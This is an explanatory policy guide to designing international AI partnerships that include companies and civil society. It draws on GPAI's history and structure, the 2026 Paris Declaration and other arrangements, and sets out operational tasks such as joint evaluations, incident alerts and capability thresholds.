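# How to design international AI partnerships that include companies and civil society

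## What a plurilateral AI partnership is and which ones exist

A plurilateral AI partnership is a standing arrangement through which a limited group of governments works together on artificial intelligence (AI), often with companies and civil society. Civil society includes non-governmental organisations and, in some bodies, trade unions and university researchers. A prominent example is the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI), which began in 2020 and joined with the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental organisation, in 2024. In European Union (EU) law, GPAI means "general-purpose AI" instead.

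Such partnerships have mostly produced principles, reports and shared methods. It is harder to design one that can also test a model or pass on a warning, and that has information about what the leading AI developers are doing.

### Four terms

A plurilateral partnership is one that more than two governments, but not all, have chosen to join. Trade negotiators use the word for agreements that bind only the members that accept them, such as the World Trade Organization's agreement on government procurement. GPAI is plurilateral because 46 countries and the EU belong to it, according to the OECD's *About the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI)*, while the United Nations (UN) has 193 member states.

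"Multilateral" is a looser word, and it causes misunderstandings. *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Natorski, 2025) starts from the political scientist John Ruggie's definition, under which three or more states are enough if they coordinate their relations on general principles. GPAI meets this definition. Natorski also describes Vincent Pouliot's narrower usage, in which multilateral dialogue is inclusive and does not discriminate between states, and so differs from "minilateralism" and coalitions of the willing. A government that has the narrower sense in mind will expect any state to be able to join, so founders who intend to keep the group small should avoid the word.

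A multi-stakeholder body gives governments, companies, civil society and technical experts each a recognised role, though not necessarily an equal one. In GPAI, representatives of business, civil society, trade unions and the technical community sit with ministers on the Council, which sets strategic direction. In the Plenary, which approves the work programme and decides on new members, they are observers who may speak but have no part in decisions. Natorski argues that this is the general pattern in international AI forums, and that states keep the decisive say over agendas, negotiations and how non-binding commitments are carried out, even though the line between states and other participants may look blurred. Natorski's evidence, which comes from public documents and first-hand observation of UN and military AI meetings, stops in mid-2025, before several of the arrangements in the table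 below existed. A company or charity invited to join a multi-stakeholder body should therefore ask which organ it would sit on and what that organ decides.

An operational body can carry out tasks with an outside effect, such as tests, warnings or inspections, as well as publish advice. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency do operational work when they visit a plant and check a state's nuclear material against its declarations. By contrast, the declaration from the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026 contains only voluntary principles and does not require any government to do anything differently. More than 90 countries and international organisations endorsed it, according to CADE's *AI Impact Summit in New Delhi adopts declaration*. An operational body does not need binding powers, so a network that only relays warnings between governments is operational even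 if it cannot order anyone to act on them.

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, including unreleased ones. OpenAI finished training its GPT-4 model in August 2022 and released it in March 2023. During those seven months, GPT-4 was frontier AI, but hardly anyone outside the company, its partners and its invited testers could examine it. It is no longer frontier AI because newer models have since surpassed it. If a partnership's founding text defines which models it covers by name or by a fixed measure of size, the partnership will soon be overseeing the wrong systems.

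### The gap between authority and capability

Governments have the legal authority to pass laws on AI, demand documents, impose fines and keep products off their markets. But a few companies hold most of what a government would need to use that authority well: knowledge of how a model was made and how it behaved in testing, the computing power to run it at scale, and the unreleased models themselves.

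The NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Engaged, But Not Married Yet*, a policy brief for the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, states that "authority defines rules, but capability determines outcomes". It reports that industry developed nearly 90 percent of the most notable AI models in 2024, up from 60 percent a year earlier. This figure does not show how few companies build the models, because it counts a small firm's system the same as a leading laboratory's. The brief separately states that only a small number of firms have the capital and infrastructure to build frontier systems.

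A hypothetical case shows what the gap means in practice.

Suppose a developer's testers find that an unreleased model can break into software that hospitals use in thirty countries. The developer cannot order hospitals to update the software, and the thirty health ministries that could do so don't know about the danger. The developer's home government may hear first, under its own law or through a private arrangement, but it doesn't have to tell the other twenty-nine governments unless it has agreed to.

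National law can close part of this gap by requiring developers to report to their home government. But nearly all countries have no leading developer headquartered there, so these laws do little for them. A partnership is one way for those countries to get the information, and for developers to reach the authorities that can act on it.

The size of the gap depends on the model. Any government can buy access to a released model and test it as a customer would. Outside testers can go much further with an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download. The gap is widest for models that run only inside the company that made them, which are also the models for which an early warning would be most useful.

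The NYU brief also argues that existing frameworks rest on three false premises. The first is that there is a unified "private sector". A laboratory that trains frontier models, a chip maker and a bank that buys AI services want different things, and a partnership that gives "business" a single seat may fill it with someone who has never seen an unreleased model. The second is that regulators can see frontier development well enough to regulate it. The third is that existing ways of taking part give overseers the transparency they need, when a company can attend every meeting and disclose nothing. The brief leaves institutional remedies to a later paper, so it supports the claim that the gap exists and matters but provides no evidence for any particular design.

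### Why a small group might act, and what it gives up

Many international bodies decide by consensus, so a proposal passes only if no member objects. Each new member adds a possible objection. Suppose each government has a 2 percent chance of objecting to a given proposal, independently of the others. A group of *n* governments then adopts the proposal with probability 0.98ⁿ, which is about 82 percent for ten governments, 39 percent for a body with GPAI's 47 members, and 2 percent for all 193 UN member states.

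Governments move in blocs rather than objecting independently, so the true decline is probably less steep. Negotiators also rarely let a text fail; they weaken it until no one objects. Large groups therefore do reach agreements, but the terms often require little of anyone. The New Delhi summit's voluntary principles are consistent with this, although one summit cannot prove it. The UN General Assembly can avoid the veto by voting, but its resolutions on subjects such as AI are only recommendations.

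Secrecy is another reason to keep the group small. A test report that explains how to get past a model's safeguards helps an attacker as much as a defender. Each additional recipient makes a leak more likely and gives the developer another reason to refuse to share the report. A handful of governments with secure channels and trained staff can receive it, but a body of 193 members would have to cut it until it was safe for all of them, which could remove the part that defenders needed.

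Natorski observes that only a few states participate actively and continuously in the most significant international work on AI. A small group may therefore exclude fewer active partners than its size suggests. But many states stay away because they lack people and money, and a founding group made up of those already active would make their absence permanent.

A small group gives up legitimacy first, because countries outside it will live with the same models without having had a say. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, objected in Shanghai in July 2026 that AI cannot be left to "a handful of countries or a handful of companies". Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reports that he was speaking at the event where China announced its new World AI Cooperation Organization. His objection also applies to that organisation, which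 had 29 founding members at the time, and to GPAI, whose 46 countries make up about a quarter of the UN's membership.

A plurilateral agreement also loses reach, because it binds nobody outside it, and the governments and companies that matter most may be outside. A recent example is the Paris Declaration on AI safety and security, which a group of governments and companies signed on 9 November 2026. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* that the United States, China, Google and Meta had not signed, although the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussions. Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI signed even though their home government did not. Admitting companies can extend a partnership's reach into countries that stay out, but only through the companies' promises, since the government best placed to enforce those promises is not a party to the agreement.

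Adding members does not necessarily extend a partnership's reach, which depends on which governments and developers take part. A group of ninety that lacks the home governments of the leading developers may have less reach than a group of five that includes them. Adding members does more for legitimacy, but a small group can also increase its legitimacy with little effort by publishing its findings and letting others join on stated conditions.

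### The main arrangements in December 2026

The six main arrangements are not all plurilateral partnerships in the strict sense. The UN bodies are open to every member state, and the Paris Declaration is a signed text that has not yet led to a standing body. This comparison includes them because a new partnership would have to work alongside them.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES) brings together government bodies that test AI models. It was called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes until December 2025. Its members set out its purpose in a mission statement in November 2024. The G7, a group of seven large advanced economies in which the EU also takes part, created the Hiroshima process. In October 2023 it published a code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI. In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created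 the UN's scientific panel on AI and the Global Dialogue through resolution 79/325.

The signatory counts for the Paris declaration differ between two government publications. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), dated 9 November, lists six governments, ten companies and four civil society organisations, and describes the text as open to new endorsements. A day later, Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) listed nine governments, adding Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. It listed nine companies, leaving out the Japanese firm Sakana AI, and had no civil society signatories.

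The World AI Cooperation Organization had 29 founding members on 16 July 2026, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) reports that eight more countries had signed by 31 July, which makes 37. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), from RCC, a communications body of mostly post-Soviet states, describes the organisation's functions. Countries can belong to both this organisation and GPAI. AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026) lists Brazil and Serbia, both GPAI members, among the founding signatories.

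| Arrangement | Members | Part played by companies and civil society | Powers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPAI | 46 countries and the EU | Seats on the Council; observers in the Plenary | Endorses policy advice; approves its own work programme | OECD |
| NAAIMES | Ten founding members: nine countries and the EU | Not members | Joint tests and shared evaluation methods; no binding powers | Mission statement, 2024 |
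| G7 Hiroshima process | Seven countries and the EU | Companies report voluntarily on a code of conduct; no part in G7 decisions | Issues voluntary principles and a code | G7 code of conduct, 2023 |
| Paris Declaration | Nine governments | Signatories: nine or ten companies; four civil society organisations on the Canadian list | Political commitments only | Government.nl; Prime Minister of Canada |
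| UN scientific panel and Global Dialogue | Panel: 40 experts; Dialogue: all 193 UN member states | Panel experts serve in a personal capacity; companies and civil society join the Dialogue | Panel reports on evidence; Dialogue discusses; neither can bind | UN resolution 79/325 |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | 37 signatory countries | None in the founding announcement | Harmonises technical standards; supports interoperability and open source | Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs; Fudan University; RCC |

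### The design decisions, in order

Anyone who sets up or restructures a partnership has to settle the points below. GPAI has already tried several of the options, so its record is the natural place to begin. Older institutions provide more evidence, especially on the roles of companies and civil society. In some of them, governments decide and other participants supply expertise, while in others, companies, workers or civil society groups vote.

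1. The tasks, and whether they need a new body. A warning network and a standards forum need different members, staff and rules, so this comes before everything else.
2. The role of companies. The tasks determine what the partnership needs from developers, and on which questions their interests should keep them away from the decision.
3. The role of civil society, including who chooses its representatives and who pays for their time.
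4. Direct contact with frontier AI development. A seat for companies does not by itself give anyone sight of an unreleased model, so access needs terms of its own.
5. The member governments and the decision rules. Founders can choose members better once they know which governments host the developers, employ capable testers or can act on a warning.
6. The legal form, the budget and the review. These should follow from the earlier choices, because a body that handles confidential test results needs firmer legal protection and steadier money than one that publishes reports.

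## Learn from the Global Partnership on AI

GPAI has had much of what a partnership's founders usually ask for: heads of government who championed it, a permanent secretariat, and experts from universities, companies and civil society. But neither its original rules nor its current ones give it a way to test an unreleased model or pass on a warning. Its founders mainly wanted it to inform policy, and even that was hard to arrange.

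### From climate panel to OECD programme

On 7 June 2018, shortly before the G7 summit in Canada, Canadian Prime Minister Justin Trudeau and French President Emmanuel Macron announced that they wanted to create an International Panel on Artificial Intelligence. Simonite (2020), in *The World Has a Plan to Rein in AI*, traced the idea to the UN's Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which had helped to establish a consensus on climate change. Under the mandate Trudeau announced in December 2018, the AI panel would "conduct analysis in order to guide AI policy development". The French government's draft fact sheet, *International Panel on Artificial Intelligence*, added that participating countries would "commit to consider and advance" the panel's conclusions.

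Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom, India, New Zealand and the EU had expressed interest in the panel by May 2019, according to the Government of Canada's *Canada and France work with international community to support responsible use* (2019). The United States was the only G7 country missing. WIRED reported in January 2020 that the White House considered the panel unnecessary bureaucracy that could hold back AI development by being too cautious.

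By then the founders had renamed the project the Global Partnership on AI. Brookings' *A new institution for governing AI?* (2024) explains that the Trump administration did not want any association with the climate panel. It says the name changed as a result of US membership, but Simonite reported the new name in January 2020, and the United States did not join until May. The change looks more like a concession to persuade the United States to join.

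The Canadian release confirms that Canada held the G7 presidency in 2018 and that the founders planned to launch the panel at the Biarritz summit in 2019, under France's presidency. Brookings also misdates both presidencies, giving 2017 for Canada and 2018 for France. The United States, the only country still holding out, took over the presidency in 2020.

The United States changed its position in May 2020. The Wall Street Journal's *Artificial Intelligence Can Serve Democracy* (2020), an opinion article that the White House republished, announced that G7 technology ministers would agree to launch GPAI the next day. Michael Kratsios, the White House's chief technology officer, argued that democracies needed shared principles to counter China's record of "twisting technology", according to Inquirer's *US joins G7 artificial intelligence group to counter China* (2020). According to Brookings,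 Washington wanted the OECD to host GPAI and proposed the OECD's 2019 AI principles as its foundation.

GPAI began on 15 June 2020 with 15 founding members. The *Joint Statement from founding members of the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence* (2020) lists them as the G7 countries, Australia, India, Mexico, New Zealand, Singapore, Slovenia, South Korea and the EU. The OECD ran a secretariat for the governments, while centres in Montreal and Paris supported the experts. The experts worked in four groups on responsible AI, data governance, the future of work, and innovation and commercialisation. Canada promised up to C$15 million over five years, and the other members had not yet announced contributions when Science|Business published *Global artificial intelligence research council launches*.

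The OECD hosted GPAI's secretariat under an agreement with Canada and France that ran until December 2023. GPAI's members spent that year trying to negotiate a replacement but failed. The concept note for the arrangement that followed (GPAI, 2024) records the failure but does not explain it. The members extended the old agreement to 30 June 2024 and set up a working group, initially of 18 members, to find a lasting solution. The group offered a choice between keeping GPAI's structure but moving the secretariat out of the OECD, and merging with the OECD's own AI work while keeping the GPAI name. The Executive Council, which included officials from every member, chose the merger in March. It approved the final text on 26 June and gave ministers two days to object, instead of the usual two weeks, with silence counting as consent.

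Ministers announced the merger in New Delhi on 3 July 2024. Science|Business' *Two global AI initiatives merge, aim to involve more developing countries* (2024) described it as turning GPAI into "just another programme at the OECD", although one in which non-OECD countries could influence policy decisions. The merger brought together 44 countries, six of which did not belong to the OECD: Argentina, Brazil, India, Senegal, Serbia and Singapore.

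The members chose their new structure when the old hosting agreement was about to expire. A partnership that relies on another organisation's staff should settle in its founding text what happens if the host and the members cannot agree to renew their arrangement.

### The Brookings diagnosis

Brookings attributes GPAI's difficulties to three faults: control by the two founders, unstable funding, and a mandate that experts and governments interpreted differently. It was writing less than three months after the merger, which it expected to fix all three. GPAI's own documents strongly support the criticisms of its funding and mandate, and partly support the criticism of the founders' control.

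**Control by the founders.** GPAI's *Terms of Reference* (2022) gave formal control to the members collectively, not to Canada and France. The members jointly approved projects and appointed experts, and they settled disagreements by a two-thirds vote. The centres' formal role was "operational and administrative assistance", which in practice included organising the working groups' meetings, handling project money, and running the elections for the experts' chair and for the non-governmental seats on the Steering Committee.

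Brookings goes too far in claiming that this left other countries and organisations no clear way to contribute meaningfully. The 2022 rules let other members' national AI institutes support projects, with the Executive Council's approval. In their report for that year, GPAI's experts describe working with Singapore on privacy technology and receiving significant funding from the United Kingdom for a catalogue of climate-related data. But these countries joined individual projects, while Canada and France paid for the permanent staff who supported every project.

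**GPAI's funding was unstable.** Members were supposed to pay for the secretariat in equal shares, but contributions were voluntary, and members committed them one year at a time. The centres were not entitled to any of that money. Brookings blames the uncertainty for frequent staff turnover. GPAI's published documents neither confirm nor contradict this.

GPAI's *Multistakeholder Expert Group Annual Report* (2023) lists 25 projects for 2024, 12 of them new. The new projects needed more than the basic project budget, which came from Canada and France, so the experts invited governments to "adopt" them. One proposal, which had no funding of its own and needed a sponsor, was to audit whether AI developers complied with safety codes of conduct. This was probably the closest GPAI's experts came to proposing an operational task for frontier AI.

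The 2018 plan was for a panel that would guide policy, but the 2022 rules confined GPAI to putting agreed principles into practice rather than "developing high-level AI norms or policy". According to Brookings, the United States and some large European countries had insisted on this limit from the outset, while many experts who joined believed their role was to make policy recommendations.

The experts' 2022 report suggests that the misunderstanding lasted. It welcomed the revised rules, which ministers approved in Tokyo that November. But in the foreword, the experts' chair, Joanna Shields, said GPAI's role was to "set the standards for using this rapidly-developing technology". One of the report's 12 recommendations was that governments consider the merits of a formal framework for regulating AI, or of industry guidelines.

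Brookings describes a "dearth of useful outputs", but the experts' own 2023 report counts 18 projects delivered that year and claims that governments had incorporated some of the experts' work into executive orders and AI directives. The report does not identify those orders or directives, so readers cannot check the claim from the report alone.

"Dearth" is an unfair description of how much GPAI's experts produced. By 2022 they had worked with the OECD on measuring the environmental effects of AI computing, written a guide to intellectual property for start-ups, and catalogued AI tools for use in pandemics. The weakness was that a report or prototype had little effect unless a government took it up. The experts recognised this, and their main request in 2022 was that GPAI strengthen the connection between experts and member governments "in practical and meaningful ways".

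GPAI's response to ChatGPT shows how informal that connection was. OpenAI released the chatbot on 30 November 2022. The United States asked Inma Martinez, who had succeeded Shields, for a quick analysis of what generative AI would change. She called the working groups' leaders together in January 2023, and experts and governments met for a "town hall" on 15 May, five and a half months after the release. In the 2023 report, Martinez attributes even this response to a direct relationship with one member government. A partnership that has to react to new models needs a formal route for such requests, with a deadline for answering them.

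### The access that GPAI never had

GPAI also lacked access to frontier AI. Brookings does not list this fault, but it matters more than the other three for a partnership that needs to know what the leading developers are doing.

GPAI did include people from those developers. Jack Clark of Anthropic and Pushmeet Kohli of DeepMind were in its responsible AI group in 2022, though neither is on the group's list for 2023. The experts' report for 2022 warned that large "foundational models" were opaque, and that companies did most of the technical research on them because it needed so much computing power. But GPAI's experts took part as individuals, not as representatives of their employers. Nothing in the rules called for them to share information about their companies' models, and membership created no legally binding obligations for governments either.

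Of the partnership's roughly 150 experts in 2023, 56 percent came from science, 21 percent from industry, 8 percent from civil society and 2 percent from trade unions, so the mix did not favour companies. A larger industry share would not have helped without a duty to disclose.

A project on social media met the same obstacle. Its experts designed a way for platforms to study whether their recommender systems, which choose what each user sees, move people towards harmful content. The method protected users' personal data and the companies' intellectual property. The experts then had to persuade companies to use it, and their plan for 2023 still listed a study with a social media company as future work.

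### How GPAI has worked since the merger

The June 2024 concept note sets out the current structure. Members take part "on equal footing", whether or not they belong to the OECD, although their budget ultimately forms part of the OECD's overall budget.

| Body | Who takes part | What it does | Can it decide? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Council | Ministers from all members; senior representatives of the stakeholder groups | Gives high-level direction; usually meets once a year | Endorses the Plenary's outputs and decisions |
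| Plenary | All members; stakeholder groups, support centres and leaders of expert groups as observers | Adopts the work programme and budget, admits members, approves outputs | Yes, by consensus of the members |
| Steering Group | Some members; stakeholder groups, support centres and leaders of expert groups | Prepares proposals between Plenary meetings, about once a month | No |
| Expert community | More than 500 specialists whom members nominate or the Secretariat invites | Advises and works on projects | No |
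| Support centres | Nationally funded institutes in Montreal, Paris and Tokyo | Propose and run practical projects | No |

The stakeholder groups are business, civil society, trade unions and the technical community. Other countries and intergovernmental organisations can observe the Plenary if its members agree by consensus.

The Plenary holds most of the power. It meets at least twice a year and can also make decisions in writing between meetings. Delegates receive documents three weeks before a meeting, which gives them time to consult their ministries. Any member can block a report, a budget or the admission of a new member.

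Companies and civil society groups may have more influence in the Steering Group. It makes no decisions, but anyone on it can propose agenda items and projects, and it comments on outlines before the Plenary sees them.

A report becomes an official GPAI output in five steps:

1. The Secretariat drafts an outline with the relevant experts, on a subject in the work programme.
2. The Steering Group comments on the outline, and then the Plenary does.
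3. The Secretariat writes the full document in consultation with the experts.
4. The Plenary approves and declassifies the document, or sends back comments.
5. The Secretariat publishes it with the GPAI and OECD logos.

These steps take at least six months or so if the outline goes to one Plenary meeting and the final text to the next. Written decisions can speed this up, but the procedure is still much better suited to studies than to a warning that a new model can break into hospital software.

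Experts can also run projects outside the work programme, under a separate "affiliated" brand. They tell the members through the Secretariat, and the members have three weeks to comment on the proposal and the use of the brand. The concept note does not say whether one member's objection can stop the project. This work gets no money from GPAI's budget and can carry the full GPAI brand only if the Plenary approves the result.

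Databases follow a lighter procedure, which may be more useful for an operational body. The Plenary comments on a proposed database before it goes live, and the Secretariat then updates it without seeking approval for each change. Governments could treat a warning service the same way, agreeing once on what counts as a warning and who receives it, then letting staff issue individual warnings.

### What the merger fixed

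The merger largely ended the founders' control. A single Secretariat now supports the governments and the experts, and each centre has one seat on a body that takes no decisions. But the centres' own governments still fund them and decide what they do, as OECD officials told Science|Business. The Secretariat has also gained influence because its staff now draft the reports.

Funding is steadier now that the Secretariat relies mainly on the OECD's core budget. Members outside the OECD pay a smaller annual fee than GPAI members did before. Practical projects are less secure because the centres depend on three national budgets and experts must find their own money for affiliated work.

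The merger settled the argument over the mandate by bringing GPAI into the policy work that its old rules had excluded. Its members can now discuss AI governance and approve guidance for governments, and experts have a clearer route to the officials who write policy. In return, the experts gave up formal power, since the present Steering Group has nothing to vote on. They had held half of the 12 seats on the old Steering Committee, which drew up the work plan and settled disputes by a two-thirds vote. The GPAI website for 2023–24 lists six members from outside government and only five from governments, so the experts were for a time the majority.

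Experts also lost the right to publish under GPAI's name without the governments' approval. Before the merger, a report needed the consent of the experts who led the project and carried a disclaimer that the views were theirs. Under the rules, governments could comment on drafts but not veto them. This made the reports easy for governments to ignore. Reports are now official, but any member can block them. A partnership that tests models should let technical staff publish test results in their own name, and governments can decide separately what to do about them.

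The move to consensus has made decisions easier to block. Under the old rules, more than a third of the members had to vote against a proposal to defeat it. The old rules also let ministers expel, by a two-thirds vote, a member that had abandoned GPAI's values, but the concept note contains no such procedure. Brookings expected the enlarged partnership to be "small enough to be agile", but deciding by consensus makes that harder.

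The merger did not give GPAI access to frontier models. The concept note neither requires companies to share information nor creates a secure channel for receiving it.

### What GPAI produced in 2025 and 2026

GPAI's ministers met in New Delhi on 20 February 2026, alongside the AI Impact Summit, with Singapore and South Korea as co-chairs. They welcomed Malta and Saudi Arabia as new members. The summary statement by the co-chairs, which GPAI (2026) published after the meeting, lists these key projects:

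- wider tracking of national AI policies, with new live data on computing capacity and investment
- improvements to the reporting framework of the G7's Hiroshima process
- analysis of new developments, including AI agents, which carry out tasks with limited supervision
- more open-source tools for a public catalogue of ways to make AI trustworthy
- a policy toolkit for governments, including those outside GPAI
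- studies of AI in agriculture and other sectors.

Most of this is information for policymakers, and some of it could be useful to a new partnership. A government without its own AI analysts can look up what others have done in the OECD's policy database, which covers more than 80 jurisdictions and organisations. The database still needs checking. An OECD analyst updated its entry on GPAI, OECD's *Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI)* (2026), in May 2026, but the entry lists two expert centres when there were already three by the time of the merger.

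The centres do more practical work. In 2025 the Tokyo centre brought together officials and experts from South-East Asia and elsewhere to design projects, as OECD's *Advancing human-centric AI* describes. At the New Delhi meeting, the three centres reported on AI pilots, challenges and activities for young people.

None of the projects in the New Delhi statement does the kind of operational work that matters for frontier AI. The Hiroshima framework involves developers most directly, but it relies on what companies choose to report about themselves. The centres' pilots may have effects outside GPAI, but they depend on funding from the three host governments, and the co-chairs' statement does not mention any that involves an unreleased model.

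## Decide what the partnership will do and whether it needs a new body

GPAI's governments and experts disagreed for years about the partnership's purpose. The founders of a new partnership can prevent this by naming its tasks in the founding text and settling what information each task needs, who has the skills to do it and which law permits it. They can then see whether an existing organisation could do the work.

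### Five operational tasks

In a joint evaluation, testers from several governments examine the same model with agreed methods and compare their results. They need the model, preferably before release, and enough computing power to run it thousands of times. They also need specialists in the danger they are testing for, since a software engineer cannot judge whether a model's advice on growing a virus would work. If the developer agrees to provide the model, a contract is enough. If it refuses, only its home government, or the government of a market it depends on, is likely to have the legal power to compel it in practice.

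Incident alerts are warnings to governments and companies that a model has caused serious harm or come close to it. Alerts have to go out early, so staff must work from incomplete reports. The partnership needs someone on duty at all hours who can tell a serious report from a false alarm, and a shared severity scale, so that "serious" means the same thing in every country. It needs legal permission to share confidential information, but not the power to give orders. Companies also need to know that warning each other will not break competition law.

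Common standards set out how to test a model, classify an incident or protect a model from theft. The people drafting them need evidence about which methods work, and developers hold much of it. Nobody needs legal powers to write a standard, but nobody has to follow it until a regulator adopts it or a customer writes it into a contract.

A compliance check establishes whether a company or government has kept a promise. The checkers need internal records, such as test results and logs of training runs, to compare with a company's published account. They also need a legal right to see documents and question staff, and failing the check must have some consequence. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, argue that it is possible to constrain frontier development and deployment in ways that outsiders can verify and audit. Even if they are right, a promise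 signed at a summit does not give anyone legal access to records or staff.

The last task is to convene governments when a model crosses a capability threshold, a level of ability fixed in advance that triggers a response. One example is the ability to break into a hospital's network without human help. For this task, the partnership needs recent test results, including for unreleased models, and a measure its members have already accepted. It needs no power over companies, but someone must have the authority to declare that a model has crossed the threshold and to summon ministers. The developer's home government may dispute the finding, so no single member should be able to block the meeting.

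A compliance check requires a standard, and nobody can declare that a model has crossed a threshold without evaluating it. A partnership that can start only one task should probably start with alerts, because they depend least on the other tasks and need little legal power.

### Who can supply what

The political scientists Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal (2009), in *The Governance Triangle*, studied schemes that regulate international business, such as codes on factory labour and certificates for well-managed forests. They placed each scheme in a triangle with states, firms and NGOs at the corners, according to how much each group shared in running it. They argue that effective regulation takes four competencies:

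- independence from the firms under regulation
- representativeness of the people whom the rules affect
- expertise in the technology and the business
- operational capacity, meaning the resources and authority to carry decisions out.

No corner of the triangle has all four competencies, which is their main reason for expecting schemes that combine the groups to do better. The table applies the competencies to frontier AI. Independent evaluators and universities have their own row because they do not fit neatly into any corner.

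| Actor | Independence | Representativeness | Expertise | Operational capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Governments | Usually good; weaker where a developer is a national champion or a major supplier | Strongest, but only for their own publics | Thin outside a few testing institutes | Laws, inspectors, fines, emergency services |
| Frontier developers | None where their own models are concerned | Owners and customers | Strongest | The models, the computing power and the off switch |
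| Civil society | Good if developers do not fund it | Particular groups and causes | Rights and harms; technical in some groups | Little beyond research and publicity |
| Evaluators and universities | Depends on who pays them and who grants access | Little | Strong in testing | Can test once they have access |

Each task needs a different mix of participants. A network for sharing alerts needs both developers, who learn of problems early, and governments, which have the power to act on them. Independence matters most in a compliance check, and a company that helps to judge its own case or a competitor's would undermine the result. A meeting of ministers mainly needs to be representative, and developers cannot make it so.

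An NGO that doubts a factory's certificate can talk to workers at the gate, and anyone can photograph a felled forest, but it is much harder to learn anything about an unreleased AI model without the developer's help. Civil society's independence is therefore less useful in AI than it was in Abbott and Snidal's cases, unless someone arranges access.

### What the Paris Declaration commits its signatories to

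The Paris Declaration of 9 November 2026 is a useful test of the task list because both governments and companies signed it, and it covers evaluation, standards and warnings. The text on Government.nl, which nine governments and nine companies had signed, sets out three commitments, none of them legally binding. In the table, a duty is "firm" if the signatories "commit" or "agree" to carry it out and no clause lets them decide later whether to do so.

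| Commitment | Firm duties | Conditional or exploratory promises |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation and risk management | Establish a common framework; publish non-sensitive findings in a standard format; create a public repository | What the repository "could" contain; a role for NAAIMES, which signatories only "recognize" |
| Responsibility and accountability | Comply with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise; disclose models' capabilities, limitations and known risks; build ways to shut models down | Support for independent evaluation "where appropriate"; clearer liability law; work on internal governance |
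| Information sharing and early warning | Governments offer confidential channels for whistleblowers | Align the classification of incidents; share news of them; explore whether a cooperation mechanism would help |

The shutdown duty is the most concrete. It applies during training and internal use as well as after release, so it includes models that no outsider has seen. But it covers only operations the developer controls, which excludes copies of an open-weight model that other people run. For those models, developers only acknowledge the risk that users will remove the safeguards.

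The duty to comply with safety standards applies only where a national authority has set or recognised a standard. The promise on independent evaluation is weaker still. Developers will support such evaluation where it is appropriate, proportionate to the risk and "consistent with existing practices and arrangements", so a company could keep the promise without changing anything.

The third commitment matters most for an operational partnership, but it is the vaguest. The signatories commit policymakers, researchers and developers to early warning systems and call rapid alerts "essential". Yet they only recognise "the value" of sharing information about serious incidents and of exploring whether a mechanism would help. They don't specify who will tell whom, name a contact point or set a deadline for reporting.

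The *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (Élysée, 2026) does not mention capability thresholds or specify who would check whether signatories keep their commitments. The French presidency's version and the Dutch version list verification among the urgent priorities, but the Prime Minister of Canada published the same sentence without that word. This may be a drafting error, but signatories should agree on a single authoritative text before anyone relies on it.

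### Who did not sign, and whether the text "lacks teeth"

The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign the Declaration. Neither did the European Commission, which supervises general-purpose models under EU law, although three EU countries signed. The list of nine companies makes the Declaration seem to cover more of frontier AI than it does. Hugging Face mainly hosts other developers' models, Synthesia makes video software, and Black Forest Labs is known for image generators. Much of the second commitment applies only to "developers of frontier models", which the text does not define.

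The four civil society organisations that appear only on the Canadian list are LawZero (computer scientist Yoshua Bengio's AI safety organisation), SaferAI, AI Safety Connect and Ifri (a French foreign policy institute). None is a trade union, a consumer group or a human rights organisation. The text gives joint duties to policymakers, researchers and developers, but no task specifically to civil society groups. They could use the repository and perhaps the whistleblower channels, which are open to "other relevant stakeholders" as well as employees.

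The day after the signing, Stanciuc reported that CeSIA, an independent AI safety centre in Paris, had criticised the Declaration as too weak. She also noted that the signatories had not agreed on any shared limits on risk. CeSIA had sought such limits in 2025, when it backed a campaign for an international agreement on "red lines" that AI must not cross.

On the day of the signing, President Macron wrote in a post that Stanciuc reproduces that the meeting had obtained commitments from everyone, and that each participant's commitment would guarantee safety. This overstates the agreement, since not every government that took part signed, and it does not answer CeSIA's complaint that nothing happens to a signatory that breaks its word.

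A better defence would be that alerts and shared test methods can work without penalties, and that companies might have refused to sign a text with sanctions. That is a fair defence of a first step, but it would be more convincing if the signatories had made firm promises on alerts, which least needed enforcement powers.

### One institution, a network or the bodies that exist

Norway and Finland led a more ambitious text in September, the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models. On 21 September, the official list of signatories in the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) named the President of the European Commission and leaders or ministers from 20 countries: Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Norway, Singapore, South Africa, Spain, Türkiye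 and the United Arab Emirates. The list stayed open, which helps to explain why later counts differ. A day later, Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries and noted that the United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India had not signed.

Only five of the Declaration's nine governments are on that September list: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands and Norway. A partnership that assumed the two groups were the same would misjudge its support.

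The Call proposes dividing the work among three groups. Companies would accept mandatory testing before deployment and give qualified evaluators enough access. Governments and regional organisations would coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. UN member states would build on existing mechanisms and "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when a model crosses a capability threshold. The proposed institution would take on three of the five tasks, while evaluations and alerts could go ahead without it.

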